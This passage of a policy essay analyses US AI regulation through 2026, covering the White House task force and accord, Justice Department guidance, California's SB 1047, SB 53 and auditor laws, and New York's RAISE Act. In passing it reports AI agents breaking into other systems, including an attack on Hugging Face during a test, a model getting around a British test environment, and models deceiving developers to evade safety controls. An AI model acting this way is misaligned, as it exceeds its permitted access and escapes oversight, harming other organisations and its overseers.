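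The next day the task force declared that companies had a national security obligation to disclose such incidents and repair the harm. But its statement named no penalty or means of enforcement, according to *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (Aydogan, 2026). Clayton's later remarks suggest that no binding rule existed yet. In an interview on 17 October he called the government "the cop on the beat", but MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* reports that the task force was still considering mandatory reporting.

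Michael is designing the reporting process. On 12 November he told the task force about progress on national standards for developers, and members discussed how to encourage banks, energy companies and emergency services to report AI-powered attacks without fear of legal consequences (CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*). Three federal agencies had already published voluntary practices for preparing for and responding to incidents during the training of advanced models.

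A reporting rule would change companies' conduct more than the accord does. OpenAI and other developers often disclosed their agents' attacks weeks or months later, sometimes only after independent researchers had found them. But Anthropic reported its own visa applications five months after the first application, although no law required it to.

#### The Justice Department

The Justice Department created its own task force in a memorandum dated 13 October and published on 5 November. The group coordinates criminal and civil cases that involve AI. It also takes over an earlier group's job, under Executive Order 14365, of challenging state AI laws in court. The National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* adds that the group will advise on laws that promote innovation "without burdensome regulation". The same officials may therefore prosecute companies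 over their AI systems and also sue states that try to regulate such companies.

On 3 December the department published guidance on how prosecutors should judge the compliance programmes of companies that build or use AI. EconoTimes' *Justice Department Sets Corporate Compliance Guidance for Super Intelligence* (2026) lists controls on agents, real-time monitoring and independent testing among the subjects the guidance covers. STL.News' *DOJ AI Compliance Guidance Targets Corporate Risk* (2026) stresses that it creates no new criminal law. But prosecutors consider compliance when they decide whether to charge a company under existing law and on what terms to settle, so they might treat a company that ignored the accord's controls more harshly. No other measure since September has come as close to attaching legal consequences to poor safety practice.

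The task force has otherwise produced plans and promises. It asked the president's science advisers for a report on cybersecurity, biosecurity and "model control and accountability". Michael said on 4 November that the government would publish within two weeks a list of the laws that already apply to AI developers. In late November, Tam's *United States* still described the federal approach as largely voluntary.

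### Two kinds of capture

People who accuse AI companies of capturing their regulator mean one of two things, and evidence for one can count against the other. Sacks meant that companies seek heavy rules that smaller rivals cannot afford to follow. Others suspect that companies write light rules for themselves so that nobody else will write stricter ones.

Anthropic's draft federal bill, which the company had shared with members of Congress by early November, is a good test of Sacks's version. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the bill builds on a framework limited to developers of very large models whose yearly AI revenue exceeds $500 million or whose yearly spending on AI research exceeds $1 billion. A start-up with revenue of $50 million would be exempt unless its research spending passed that threshold. A company that wanted to drive out start-ups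 with paperwork would not exempt them. Anthropic may have included the exemption to answer critics such as Sacks, but start-ups would still benefit from it.

Other parts of the draft serve Anthropic's interests. The bill would override some state laws on outside evaluation and incident reporting. Only the Commerce Department could seek to block a model, and it would have to persuade a federal judge that the model posed a foreseeable risk of disaster in the near future, with damage above $1 billion or more than 50 people dead or badly hurt. The department would find it much harder to repeat what it did to Anthropic in June. A company can reasonably want protection from arbitrary power, but the public might prefer a government that can act before the danger is so clear.

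The government's treatment of Anthropic is the strongest evidence against Sacks's claim that the company captured its regulators by spreading fear. Captured regulators would be unlikely to take the company's best models off the market. Anthropic was also the company most closely associated with the safety framing, yet it had the worst relationship with the White House of any leading developer.

The second kind of capture has more support. Zuckerberg drafted the accord two weeks after implying that a general slowdown was unnecessary. The signatories will meet regularly to set their own standards, and the task force may go further. *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026) reports that Clayton may let industry leaders found a self-regulatory organisation for safety and security.

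Such an organisation can hold its members to account. American stockbrokers have one, which fines its members under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission, an agency Clayton once chaired. It can be strict because the commission has legal powers to support it. No federal agency has comparable powers over AI developers, so an organisation founded today would depend on its members' willingness to accept its decisions.

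Even the evidence on the accord does not prove capture. Trump opposed AI regulation before Zuckerberg texted him, so Zuckerberg may only have supplied wording for a policy the president already had. The companies also did not all want the same thing. OpenAI had called for mandatory national rules on 9 September, according to Reuters, and Anthropic kept promoting its bill after signing.

Courts may help decide how closely the companies can cooperate. Plaintiffs have filed antitrust suits over alleged coordination to "pace" AI development, and Crowell & Moring thinks the signatories' regular meetings could raise similar concerns. An agreement among competitors to slow down can protect the public or keep prices high, and antitrust law has no general exception for agreements made with good intentions.

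### Whether a pledge weakens the demand for law

Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2019) tested displacement directly in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, where "preempt" means "forestall". They ran experiments on how three groups that press for environmental rules (voters, activists and government officials) responded when companies voluntarily limited their environmental harm. Relatively modest programmes made all three groups less inclined to seek stricter government regulation. The effects were strongest when every company in the industry took part.

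An invented example shows how a modest voluntary programme can be enough to deter a campaign for a law. Suppose the law would bring a campaign group benefits worth 10, and the campaign costs 4 and has a 50 per cent chance of success. The expected benefit is 5, so the campaign is worthwhile. If companies volunteer measures worth 3, the law would add only 7. The expected benefit falls to 3.5, less than the campaign costs, so the group does not campaign. The companies have avoided a law worth 10 by volunteering measures worth 3. The result is the same if the measures are worth nothing but the group believes they are worth 3, which makes vague promises attractive to companies.

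The accord's conditions resemble those under which these effects were strongest. Its signatories include the leading American developers, and the president's signature makes it look official. Michael came close to calling displacement a purpose. He told a conference that the task force wanted a framework that would give Americans confidence in the companies, "or else" the country would get "535 legislators writing a piece of regulation that could kill the industry" (The Straits Times' *US Pentagon chief tech officer says government will detail laws*). He presented the framework as a way to prevent rules written by Congress, though he may simply have thought those rules would be bad.

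The effect is probably weaker for the accord than it was in the experiments. Participants judged a voluntary programme soon after learning about it, whereas Americans can compare the accord with what happens next, and they learned about the visa applications ten days after the signing. The accord also has no measurable target, such as the cut in pollution that an environmental programme can promise. Finally, the companies in the experiments wanted to avoid regulation, while Anthropic and OpenAI say they want some.

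The timing does not suggest that the accord has done much to displace legislation so far. Members of Congress continued to consider mandatory rules after the signing, and Clayton described his own interest in compulsory reporting as building on the accord. The accord could help a future law if people come to see the four layers as a minimum that every serious company already meets. Zuckerberg encouraged that reading when he told reporters that "this is a start". Trump had no plan to legislate, so the accord had little to displace in the White House, and any displacement would have to show in Congress.

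### From fear of catastrophe to fear of attack

Trump's partial return to AI safety owes more to security concerns than to a change of mind about catastrophic risk. The task force's announced purpose is to keep America ahead in AI, and an intelligence chief runs it. The White House was responding to a model that could find software flaws and to agents that broke into other people's systems. The export controls on Anthropic were binding, but they rested on an older law about what foreigners may obtain. Like the Italian order against ChatGPT, they show that a government can act forcefully against an AI company without a law based on the safety framing.

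In 2023 and 2024 the White House's acceptance of the safety frame rated *accepted in institutions*, and its reporting duty, though narrow and short-lived, rated *law in force*. In 2025 the ratings fell to *rejected* and *nothing*. By early December 2026 acceptance had recovered to *accepted in words*, because Trump had signed a text about monitoring alignment, but the task force is based more on American leadership and security than on the safety frame. The accord and the August framework rate *voluntary pledge*. A reporting rule with a legal basis and a penalty would return the White House to the ratings it had when Biden left office.

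## California: from the veto of SB 1047 to SB 53 and SB 813

California moved toward binding rules while the White House replaced a legal duty with voluntary pledges. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a bill on catastrophic AI risk, SB 1047, in September 2024 and signed a milder one, SB 53, a year later. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, wrote both. Newsom had already accepted that the danger was real when he vetoed SB 1047, so acceptance alone cannot explain why he signed SB 53.

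### What SB 1047 would have required

The final bill covered any model whose training used more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations and cost more than $100 million. It also covered any version of such a model that another developer had spent more than $10 million fine-tuning (training further).

Developers' duties under SB 1047 would have begun before training. Inside Global Tech, a law firm's blog, lists three: protecting the model from theft and misuse, being able to shut it down completely, and writing a safety protocol that outsiders could verify.

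Before release, the developer had to assess whether the model could cause a "critical harm", defined as helping to make a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or causing mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage through cyber attacks or autonomous crimes. According to the digest in the California Legislature's *SB 1047*, a developer also could not release a model that posed an "unreasonable risk" of such harm, and had to hire an outside auditor every year from 2026. The attorney general could sue, and a breach that caused harm could cost the developer up to 10 per cent of what it had spent on computing power for training, or 30 per cent for a repeat breach.

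Legislators amended the bill heavily before passing it. The April version, the California Legislature's *SB1047 California Artificial Intelligence* (2024), exempted developers who could "reasonably exclude" the possibility that a model had a hazardous capability or might come close to having one. That would have been hard to show for a new frontier model. The Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee proposed dropping the exemption and requiring outside audits from 2028. Legislators later brought the audits forward to 2026, so not every amendment weakened the bill.

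Other amendments narrowed what developers were responsible for. An earlier version on Plural Policy, a site that tracks bills, banned releasing a model if there was an unreasonable risk that it "can cause or enable" a critical harm. The final text changed this to "will cause or materially enable", which made it clearer that developers were not responsible for a model that only repeats information from a chemistry textbook. In August, Wiener replaced the duty to give "reasonable assurance" of safety with a duty to take "reasonable care", a standard courts already apply in negligence cases. The European Audiovisual Observatory notes that the amendments also removed the penalty for perjury and a planned state agency, the Frontier Model Division.

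The Senate passed an early version of SB 1047 by 32 votes to 1 on 21 May 2024. The Assembly passed the amended bill by 48 to 16 on 28 August, and the Senate accepted it by 30 to 9 the next day. Wiener had made concessions, but opposition in the Senate still grew, probably because the industry campaigned hard against the bill over the summer.

### Opponents' claims and the text

Supporters of SB 1047 framed it as a safety measure. The Center for AI Safety co-sponsored it, and Hinton and Bengio backed it. Wiener called it a "light-touch" bill that asked large developers to do the testing they had already promised.

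Opponents said SB 1047 would crush start-ups. Few start-ups could spend $100 million on training one model, so the bill would not have applied to most of them. It could still have hurt start-ups that build on other companies' models if those companies had become more cautious about releasing them.

The bill's text gave more support to the claim about open models, whose weights anyone can download. Campus Technology's *Anthropic Announces Cautious Support for New California AI Regulation Legislation* (2024) mentions a fear that the bill could freeze open-source AI at its 2024 level. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024), the final bill only required companies to be able to turn off models they directly controlled. They did not have to shut down copies on other people's computers, which some critics had said was impossible.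 But the ban on releasing a model with an unreasonable risk had no such limit. Anyone with a model's weights can remove its safeguards, so a developer could not have relied on them when judging whether an open release was safe. The bill could therefore have stopped the release of a very capable open model.

Opponents also warned that developers could go to prison. Early versions of the bill required developers to certify certain facts under penalty of perjury, which applies to deliberate false statements, not honest mistakes about a model's safety. The August amendments removed that penalty, so the warning no longer applied to the bill.

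### What the companies' positions revealed in 2024

Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024) lists Google, Meta and OpenAI among the opponents, and Anthropic and Elon Musk as cautious supporters.

The best evidence comes from Anthropic, which asked for specific amendments in July, got many of them, and told Newsom in August that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. By the ranking of evidence drawn from the Social Security case, this suggests that Anthropic was bargaining rather than trying to defeat the bill. Its support was lukewarm, though. Amodei later told KQED that Anthropic had "mixed feelings" because precise tests could be too rigid and quickly go out of date.

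OpenAI argued in an August 2024 letter opposing SB 1047 that the federal government, rather than the states, should regulate the safety of frontier models. No amendment to a state bill could have met that objection, so the letter doesn't show whether OpenAI also objected to the audits, the shutdown requirement or binding rules in general. Google and Meta also opposed the bill in writing. Meta had a concrete reason to object because it gave away the weights of its Llama models.

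Musk's endorsement of SB 1047 was moderately credible. The bill would have applied to his own company, xAI, but also to OpenAI, a rival he was suing.

Trade associations and investors such as Andreessen Horowitz also opposed the bill. Their opposition is good evidence about organised industry, but most of the companies they represented or funded would never have trained a covered model. They were more likely worried about losing access to open models or about future legislation.

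### The veto

Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, agreed with Wiener that the state could not "wait for a major catastrophe to occur" before it acted. He also disagreed with those who saw "no problem here to solve", and said that California might have to act alone if Congress did nothing. He rejected the bill's instrument for three reasons:

- It selected models by cost and computation, although smaller, specialised models might prove as dangerous or more so.
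- It ignored whether a system worked in a high-risk environment, and so applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large one.
- It was not based on an empirical analysis of where AI capabilities were heading.

Later events allow a partial check of the first two. The best-known incidents of 2026 involved the most capable models of OpenAI and Anthropic, not small specialised ones. Moonshot's Kimi K3 gives Newsom some support. It got around a British test environment although no released Chinese model was thought to have reached 10<sup>26</sup> operations, but it too is a large general-purpose model.

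His second objection is less convincing now that OpenAI's agents have attacked Hugging Face during a test. A law that applied only to systems deployed in high-risk environments would not have covered the attack, whereas SB 1047's duties would have begun before the models were trained.

SB 53, which Newsom signed a year later, is an even better check on his stated reasons for the veto. It uses the same threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations as SB 1047 and applies whether or not a model is used in a high-risk environment. Just after the veto, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that he did "not buy for a second" that Newsom found SB 1047 insufficiently comprehensive. One could argue in Newsom's defense that a crude threshold matters less when the duties are light, but that would mean he objected mainly to how heavy SB 1047's duties were, which he hardly mentioned.

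### From the expert group to SB 53

Newsom asked a group of researchers to propose better rules. Fortune (2024) reported that the group's leader, the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, had vocally opposed SB 1047 and that her start-up, World Labs, had raised $230 million. EIN Presswire's *As Trump moves to decimate state AI laws* names two other authors: Jennifer Tour Chayes, a dean at Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who then ran the Carnegie Endowment and has since joined Anthropic as head of global affairs.

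In its March draft, the group asked legislators to consider having companies disclose risks, having third parties evaluate models, protecting whistleblowers, and assessing whether the state needed a system for reporting harmful models (Ramirez, 2025, *California proposes recommendations for AI legislation*).

The final report came out in June. According to *California Needs AI Law to Protect from ‘Irreversible Harms,’ Experts Say* (Jackson, 2025), it found growing evidence that models could contribute to chemical, biological and nuclear dangers. It also said that rules should not be so burdensome that they curbed innovation, and that thresholds should reflect evaluations of risk and a model's reach as well as its size. It favoured outside evaluation because developers do not always volunteer information about their safety practices. The report thus endorsed one of the vetoed duties, even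 though an opponent of SB 1047 led the group that wrote it.

Wiener said in NBC News' *Anthropic backs California bill that would mandate AI transparency measures* that he had modelled SB 53 on the report, and that the new bill was about transparency while the old one had been about liability. But the final text left out compulsory audits. He predicted in Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026) that they could return under the next governor. SB 53 therefore followed the report on disclosure, where most people agreed, but not on outside evaluation, which would have constrained companies more.

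The Senate gave SB 53 final approval by 29 votes to 8 on 13 September 2025, and Newsom signed it on 29 September. The table compares it with the vetoed SB 1047. Most details on SB 53 come from the National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026).

| Subject | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (in force) | SB 53's effect on leading developers |
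|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Models above 10<sup>26</sup> operations and $100 million | Models above 10<sup>26</sup> operations; the heaviest duties only for developers with yearly revenue above $500 million | |
| Catastrophe | Mass casualties, or at least $500 million of damage | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage | |
| Safety plan | Write it before training and follow it | Publish a framework, follow it and review it every year | Codifying |
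| Release | Forbidden if the risk is unreasonable | Publish a report on the model by the time of release | Codifying for most, constraining for those who publish late |
| Shutdown capability | Required | Not required | |
| Outside audit | Every year from 2026 | Not required | |
| Internal use of models | Safety duties apply before release | Send the state summaries of catastrophic risk, normally every three months | Constraining |
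| Incidents | Report within 72 hours | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | Constraining |
| Whistleblowers | Protected | Protected, with an anonymous channel at large developers | Constraining |
| Largest penalty | A share of the cost of training | $1 million per violation | |

Under SB 1047, a company that spent $100 million on computing power for a model could have faced a $10 million penalty for a first breach that caused harm. SB 53 caps the penalty for one violation at $1 million, which a company with $20 billion in annual revenue earns in less than half an hour.

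The most visible duty, publishing a framework, codifies existing practice, since most leading developers had already promised a framework at Seoul and produced one. The duty to report on a model by the time it is released would have constrained Google in the case of Gemini 2.5 Pro. The duties that constrain companies mostly concern information they would otherwise keep to themselves, and none lets the state stop a release.

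### What the companies asked for in 2025

Anthropic endorsed SB 53 before the final vote, calling it a "solid path" towards thoughtful governance. Amodei told KQED that the bill could have gone further. He liked that it distinguished between large and small companies, because Anthropic did not want to stifle competition "or even just be accused of stifling competition". The endorsement is real evidence of support, since the outcome was still uncertain. But Anthropic already did most of what the bill required, so it would have to change little if the bill passed.

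OpenAI wrote to Newsom in August without naming the bill. It asked California to avoid duplicating the rules of "similar democratic regimes" (OpenAI, 2025), and described this in a blog post as harmonising state rules with national and global standards. Its main request, which PYMNTS quotes, was that the state consider a developer compliant if it had either signed a parallel framework such as the EU's Code of Practice or made a safety agreement with a federal agency.

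The first option was defensible because the EU's Code is stricter than SB 53 in places. The second would have let a company replace its legal duties to California with a voluntary agreement that either side could end. OpenAI already had such an agreement and had said it would sign the Code, so it was in effect asking for its own exemption. California would also have lost its incident reports, since signatories of the Code send theirs to the EU. The letter is good evidence that OpenAI wanted to avoid separate state duties. AI News reports that Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, sharply criticised the letter.

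The San Francisco Standard's *Newsom signs AI safety law opposed by Meta, Google, OpenAI* (2025) reports that Meta, Google's parent Alphabet, OpenAI and the trade group TechNet lobbied against SB 53 and said they preferred uniform federal rules. Collin McCune of Andreessen Horowitz conceded that the law had some thoughtful provisions but said the "biggest danger" was the precedent it set for states to lead on AI regulation.

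#### Whether the named clauses had been the real objection

SB 53 removed nearly everything that opponents had complained about in 2024. It leaves most start-ups alone, does not ban open models or criminalise honest misjudgements, and drops the audits and the shutdown duty. Google, Meta and OpenAI still opposed the bill, so their objections cannot have been only about those clauses.

This counts against some companies' sincerity more than others'. OpenAI had asked for federal rules in 2024, so its argument was at least consistent. McCune said openly that he feared later laws more than this one, and employers in 1935 had reason for the same fear. Some of the lobbying may also have been bargaining over terms, since Wiener did drop the audits. Among these companies, only Anthropic's behaviour fits a dispute over specific clauses, because it moved from mixed feelings to clear support as the duties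 became more flexible.

Whether the others sincerely wanted a federal law, or only wanted to be free of state laws, depends on what they did in Congress.

### What SB 53 has done since January 2026

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, before the state was fully ready for it. Mondaq's *How GCs Can Get Ahead Of California's Transparency In Frontier Artificial Intelligence* noted that the Office of Emergency Services had not yet released its incident reporting system, although companies could use the contact details on its website. The office's first public summary of the reports is not due until 2027, so outsiders cannot yet tell how often companies have reported incidents.

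SB 53 did not stop Anthropic from dropping the pledge to pause in its Responsible Scaling Policy that February. The law requires a company to follow its published framework, but the company can change that framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days, so the commitments in a framework are less binding than the requirement to have one.

The same month, the Midas Project made the first public accusation of a breach. It said that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex, which OpenAI treated as highly capable at cyber attacks, without the safeguards against misalignment that its own framework required. OpenAI replied that the framework required them only for models that could also act autonomously for long periods, but admitted that the wording was ambiguous. Companies can benefit from such ambiguity when they write their own duties. By early December, the attorney general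 had announced no penalty under SB 53 over this or any other complaint.

The break-in at Hugging Face exposed a larger gap in SB 53. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) points out that the law sets a high bar for the incidents companies must report. A loss of control counts only if it kills or injures somebody, which the break-in did not. A company must also report a model that deceives its developer to get around safety controls, which might cover some of what the agents did. But a law on catastrophic AI should leave no doubt about whether a company must report that its agents attacked another company.

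#### OpenAI asks for stricter rules

In August 2026 OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had lobbied against. *OpenAI Asks California to Strengthen SB 53* (Goryachev, 2026) reports that the company wanted developers to monitor models during training and testing as well as after release, and to improve their cybersecurity. One expert told Fortune (2026) that preventing a catastrophe might be only part of OpenAI's aim. After the attack, OpenAI had to buy such safeguards anyway, and a stronger law would make its competitors pay for them too.

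The break-in can't be the only reason for the change. *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (Lehane, 2026) praised California's law and similar ones in New York and Illinois on 15 July, five days before OpenAI found out that its agents were probably responsible for the break-in. Chris Lehane had also signed the 2025 letter. By July 2026 OpenAI already had to obey SB 53, so praising the law committed it to little more. The August request is better evidence of a real change, because it named new duties that would also bind OpenAI.

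#### The attorney general's lawsuit

Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, had some influence over OpenAI before the attack. In 2025 he approved its corporate restructuring in return for a binding agreement that included a committee to review each model's safety, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026). He subpoenaed the company in September 2026 and sued it on 16 November.

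The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports Bonta's argument that the Hugging Face hack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models in a flawed environment. According to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, the suit rests on public nuisance and the state's Unfair Competition Law, both much older than SB 53. Bonta counts 80 known incidents. OpenAI answered that he had singled it out over a problem every major AI lab has identified.

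California is seeking $2,500 per violation from OpenAI, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026). If each of the 80 incidents counted as one violation, the total would be only $200,000, though courts can count violations in other ways. The state also wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up profits from the risky ones, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). Such an order could constrain OpenAI more than anything in SB 53.

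The suit shows that a state can act against a dangerous test without a law on catastrophic AI. The Unfair Competition Law also lets the state rely on breaches of other statutes, so a breach of SB 53 could still support the case. Either way, Bonta has to prove his case after the damage, whereas SB 1047 would have given him specific duties to enforce beforehand.

### Auditors before audits

On 9 September 2026 Newsom signed two laws on the people who audit AI. Neither law requires developers to undergo an audit, so the title of CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* is misleading. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* explains what the laws do require.

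SB 813 creates a voluntary official credential for "independent verification organisations", which must show the state that they can assess AI risks. If someone sues a company over harm from its model, an audit under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case, so companies may order audits to protect themselves in court.

AB 1405 requires auditors who check compliance with California's AI laws to register with the state, and bans unregistered ones starting in 2029. Auditors may not evaluate their own earlier work or have interests that could bias them. An employee who was responsible for the subject of the audit at the audited company must wait a year before working on the audit.

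These laws constrain auditors, not developers. They could still matter a great deal, because a later law requiring audits would need competent auditors. Sen. Jerry McNerney's office says in *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks* that SB 813 codifies a main recommendation of the 2025 expert report. That overstates what the bill does, since companies can still decline to be evaluated.

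The Senate had passed SB 813 by 31 votes to 7 in January, according to FastDemocracy's *SB 813*, and LegiScan's *CA SB813* records an Assembly vote of 67 to 6 on 30 August. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane announced OpenAI's support for both laws on the day Newsom signed them. This support is weak evidence because the outcome was already decided. In the same post, he called for compulsory national rules that went further than either law. The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed the laws because national and international standards were still developing, as Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports. The Alliance gave up more by opposing the laws than OpenAI did by supporting them, since it took the losing side on a popular bill.

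### The vetoed measures return

Nine days after signing the two laws, Newsom ordered state agencies to study mandatory outside verification and a "kill switch", both of which were in the bill he had vetoed. The order also moved up the start of the auditors' register to December 2027, according to Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight*.

The resulting report, dated 16 November, goes beyond SB 1047. The vetoed bill required developers to be able to shut down their own models. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* explains that officials could now order a shutdown themselves, given compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing control. The order would take effect at once, and the developer could challenge it in court. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous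 OpenAI, Anthropic releases* lists further proposals:

- compulsory testing by licensed auditors, whom the state might assign so that developers cannot choose lenient ones
- reports of critical incidents within 48 hours instead of 15 days
- limits on using AI to design AI, and disclosure of the computing power that developers use for it

These rules would constrain companies, but the legislature must approve them. Newsom leaves office in January 2027, so he will not have to sign or veto them, and he is likely to run for president. Supporting them is therefore less politically risky for him than it would have been in 2024. His successor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to put "full incident reporting and real shutdown authority into law". That promise matters more, because Becerra will have to deal with the companies afterwards. Anthropic said it was encouraged by the report but did not endorse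 the shutdown power.

The incidents and the industry's weaker resistance to outside evaluation better explain why the vetoed measures came back than a change in acceptance of the safety framing does, since Newsom described the danger in 2024 much as he did in 2026. Acceptance did matter to SB 53. Wiener took up the subject because of that danger, and the bill's definition of catastrophic risk and its clause on models that deceive their developers make little sense without the safety framing. But the companies' existing practice largely determined which duties could pass.

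California ranks as *accepted in institutions* because it has an office that receives reports on catastrophic risk and has twice convened experts to study that risk. SB 53 ranks as *law in force*, and the auditing laws rank as *law enacted*. Bonta's suit would move California's safety rules to *law enforced* only if he relied on SB 53 as well as the older laws. The November proposals will rank as *bill proposed* once a legislator introduces them, which can happen from 7 December.

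## New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315

SB 53 became a template for other states. New York's legislature had passed a stricter bill, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, in June 2025, three months before Newsom signed SB 53. By March 2026, Governor Kathy Hochul had replaced most of its text with California's. The law still addresses catastrophic risk, but it no longer prohibits developers from releasing a model that could cause a catastrophe.

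### Signing a law on condition that it changes

A New York governor can sign or veto a bill but cannot rewrite it. The governor can agree on changes with legislative leaders and then sign the original bill. The legislature passes the changes in its next session as a separate bill, called a chapter amendment.

The RAISE Act would have died if Hochul had not signed it by the end of 2025, which gave her leverage over its sponsors, Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assembly member Alex Bores. In December she proposed to strike out the entire bill, as Lapowsky reported in *New York’s governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act into an SB 53 copycat*. The replacement came almost word for word from SB 53, according to City & State (2025), although the sponsors had wanted a stronger law than California's. City & State reports that legislative leaders strengthened her proposal after a stalemate, and she signed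 the bill on 19 December.

According to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models*, legislators introduced the amendment on 6 January 2026, the second chamber passed it on 11 March, and Hochul signed it on 27 March. The original text was due to take effect 90 days after it became law, which was 19 March by a simple count. That stricter version may therefore have technically been in force for about a week, until the amendment moved the start date to 1 January 2027.

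The table compares the June text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) with the amending bill the Senate published in 2026. "Distillation" in the first row means training a smaller model on a larger one's output.

| Subject | Passed in June 2025 | Final version | Origin of the final wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covered models | Above 10<sup>26</sup> operations and $100 million in computing costs; models distilled from these for more than $5 million | Above 10<sup>26</sup> operations | Hochul's draft, following SB 53 |
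| Developers with the heaviest duties | Those that had spent more than $100 million on computing to train frontier models | Those with yearly revenue above $500 million | Hochul's draft, following SB 53 |
| Release | Forbidden if it creates an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm | No such ban | Hochul's draft, following SB 53 |
| Casualties that count as a catastrophe | 100 or more deaths or serious injuries | More than 50 | Hochul's draft, following SB 53 |
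| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours, or 24 if people are in imminent danger | Legislators kept the 72 hours; SB 53 allows 15 days |
| Largest penalty | $10 million, then $30 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million | SB 53 has the $1 million; the $3 million came from the negotiations |
| Court orders to stop a violation | Available | Not in the law | Hochul's draft, following SB 53 |
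| Supervision | Attorney general and homeland security division | Attorney general and a new office in the Department of Financial Services | The negotiations; neither the June text nor SB 53 has the office |

The ban on dangerous releases was the most restrictive duty in the June text. It also covered a company's internal use of a dangerous model, except for purposes such as training and testing. The ban would not have stopped the test that led to the break-in at Hugging Face.

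The 72-hour deadline was the legislators' clearest success, but developers now have to report fewer kinds of incidents. The June text covered incidents in which a model acted without a user's request, if the incident gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. The break-in would probably have qualified under that text, but it may not under the final version, which adopts SB 53's narrower definition.

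New York still forbids a large developer to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state unless it has filed a disclosure statement about its ownership and contacts and paid its share of the new office's costs. The penalty for failing to file is $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year. A company with annual revenue of $500 million takes in that amount in less than seven hours.

The new office is a gain for the sponsors because it can write rules and consider further reporting duties without a new vote in the legislature. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law* says that New York and California require identical safety frameworks. New York's text is slightly firmer, though, because it requires developers to describe "in detail" how they handle each subject.

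### Who asked for the weaker version

In her signing memorandum, Hochul objected that the bill would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). That is a fair criticism of the release ban, because the June text never defined an "unreasonable" risk, but it does not explain why she also wanted to cut the maximum penalty for a first violation by 90 per cent.

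Bloomberg Government's *Tech Groups Ramp Up Lobbying With NY Gov. Hochul on AI Measure* (2025) reports that the trade groups NetChoice and the American Innovators Network failed to stop the RAISE Act in the legislature, and that tech groups then pressed Hochul to reject it. Alphabet and Meta concentrated their lobbying spending on bills like it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Big Tech Spends Big on NY AI Regulation Lobbying* (2025). In Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch*, Gounardes compared the pressure to the fight over his earlier bill on social media. Bores said he had shown the leading AI companies a draft about a year before. Some engaged closely with the text, while others chose not to comment.

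Bloomberg Government's *NY's Hochul Seeks Narrower AI Regulatory Bill Opposed by Tech* (2025) noted that Hochul's draft would have removed key provisions the industry opposed. The American Prospect concluded that she had sided with tech interests, but also reported that supporters of the bill had held a fundraiser for her. Because money came from both sides, donations alone cannot explain her choice.

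Hochul could also have proposed California's text because she wanted uniform rules. Leading the Future, a political committee funded by the AI industry that later campaigned against Bores, warned of a "chaotic patchwork of state rules" in an advertisement quoted by WRVO (2025). Copying California's text addressed much of that complaint. The public record shows that she proposed the text, but not whether lobbyists, the wish for uniformity or her own doubts mattered most.

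Legislators, not Governor Hochul, made some of the cuts to the RAISE Act. An early version required outside audits and protected whistleblowers, but legislators dropped both provisions before passing the bill.

Hochul did all this without having to deny the danger. The amended act says that advanced AI could have capabilities that pose catastrophic risks, and it adds a model's escape from human control to the definition of catastrophic risk. It also states that the major developers have "already voluntarily established the creation, use, and publication of frontier AI frameworks". Legislators seldom say so openly that a rule codifies existing practice. New York's legislators justified the rule by arguing that not every developer disclosed enough.

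OpenAI and Anthropic both expressed support for the law after Hochul signed it. By then the outcome was settled and the bill no longer included the ban, so their support is weak evidence that they would have accepted the June version.

### Registration in New York

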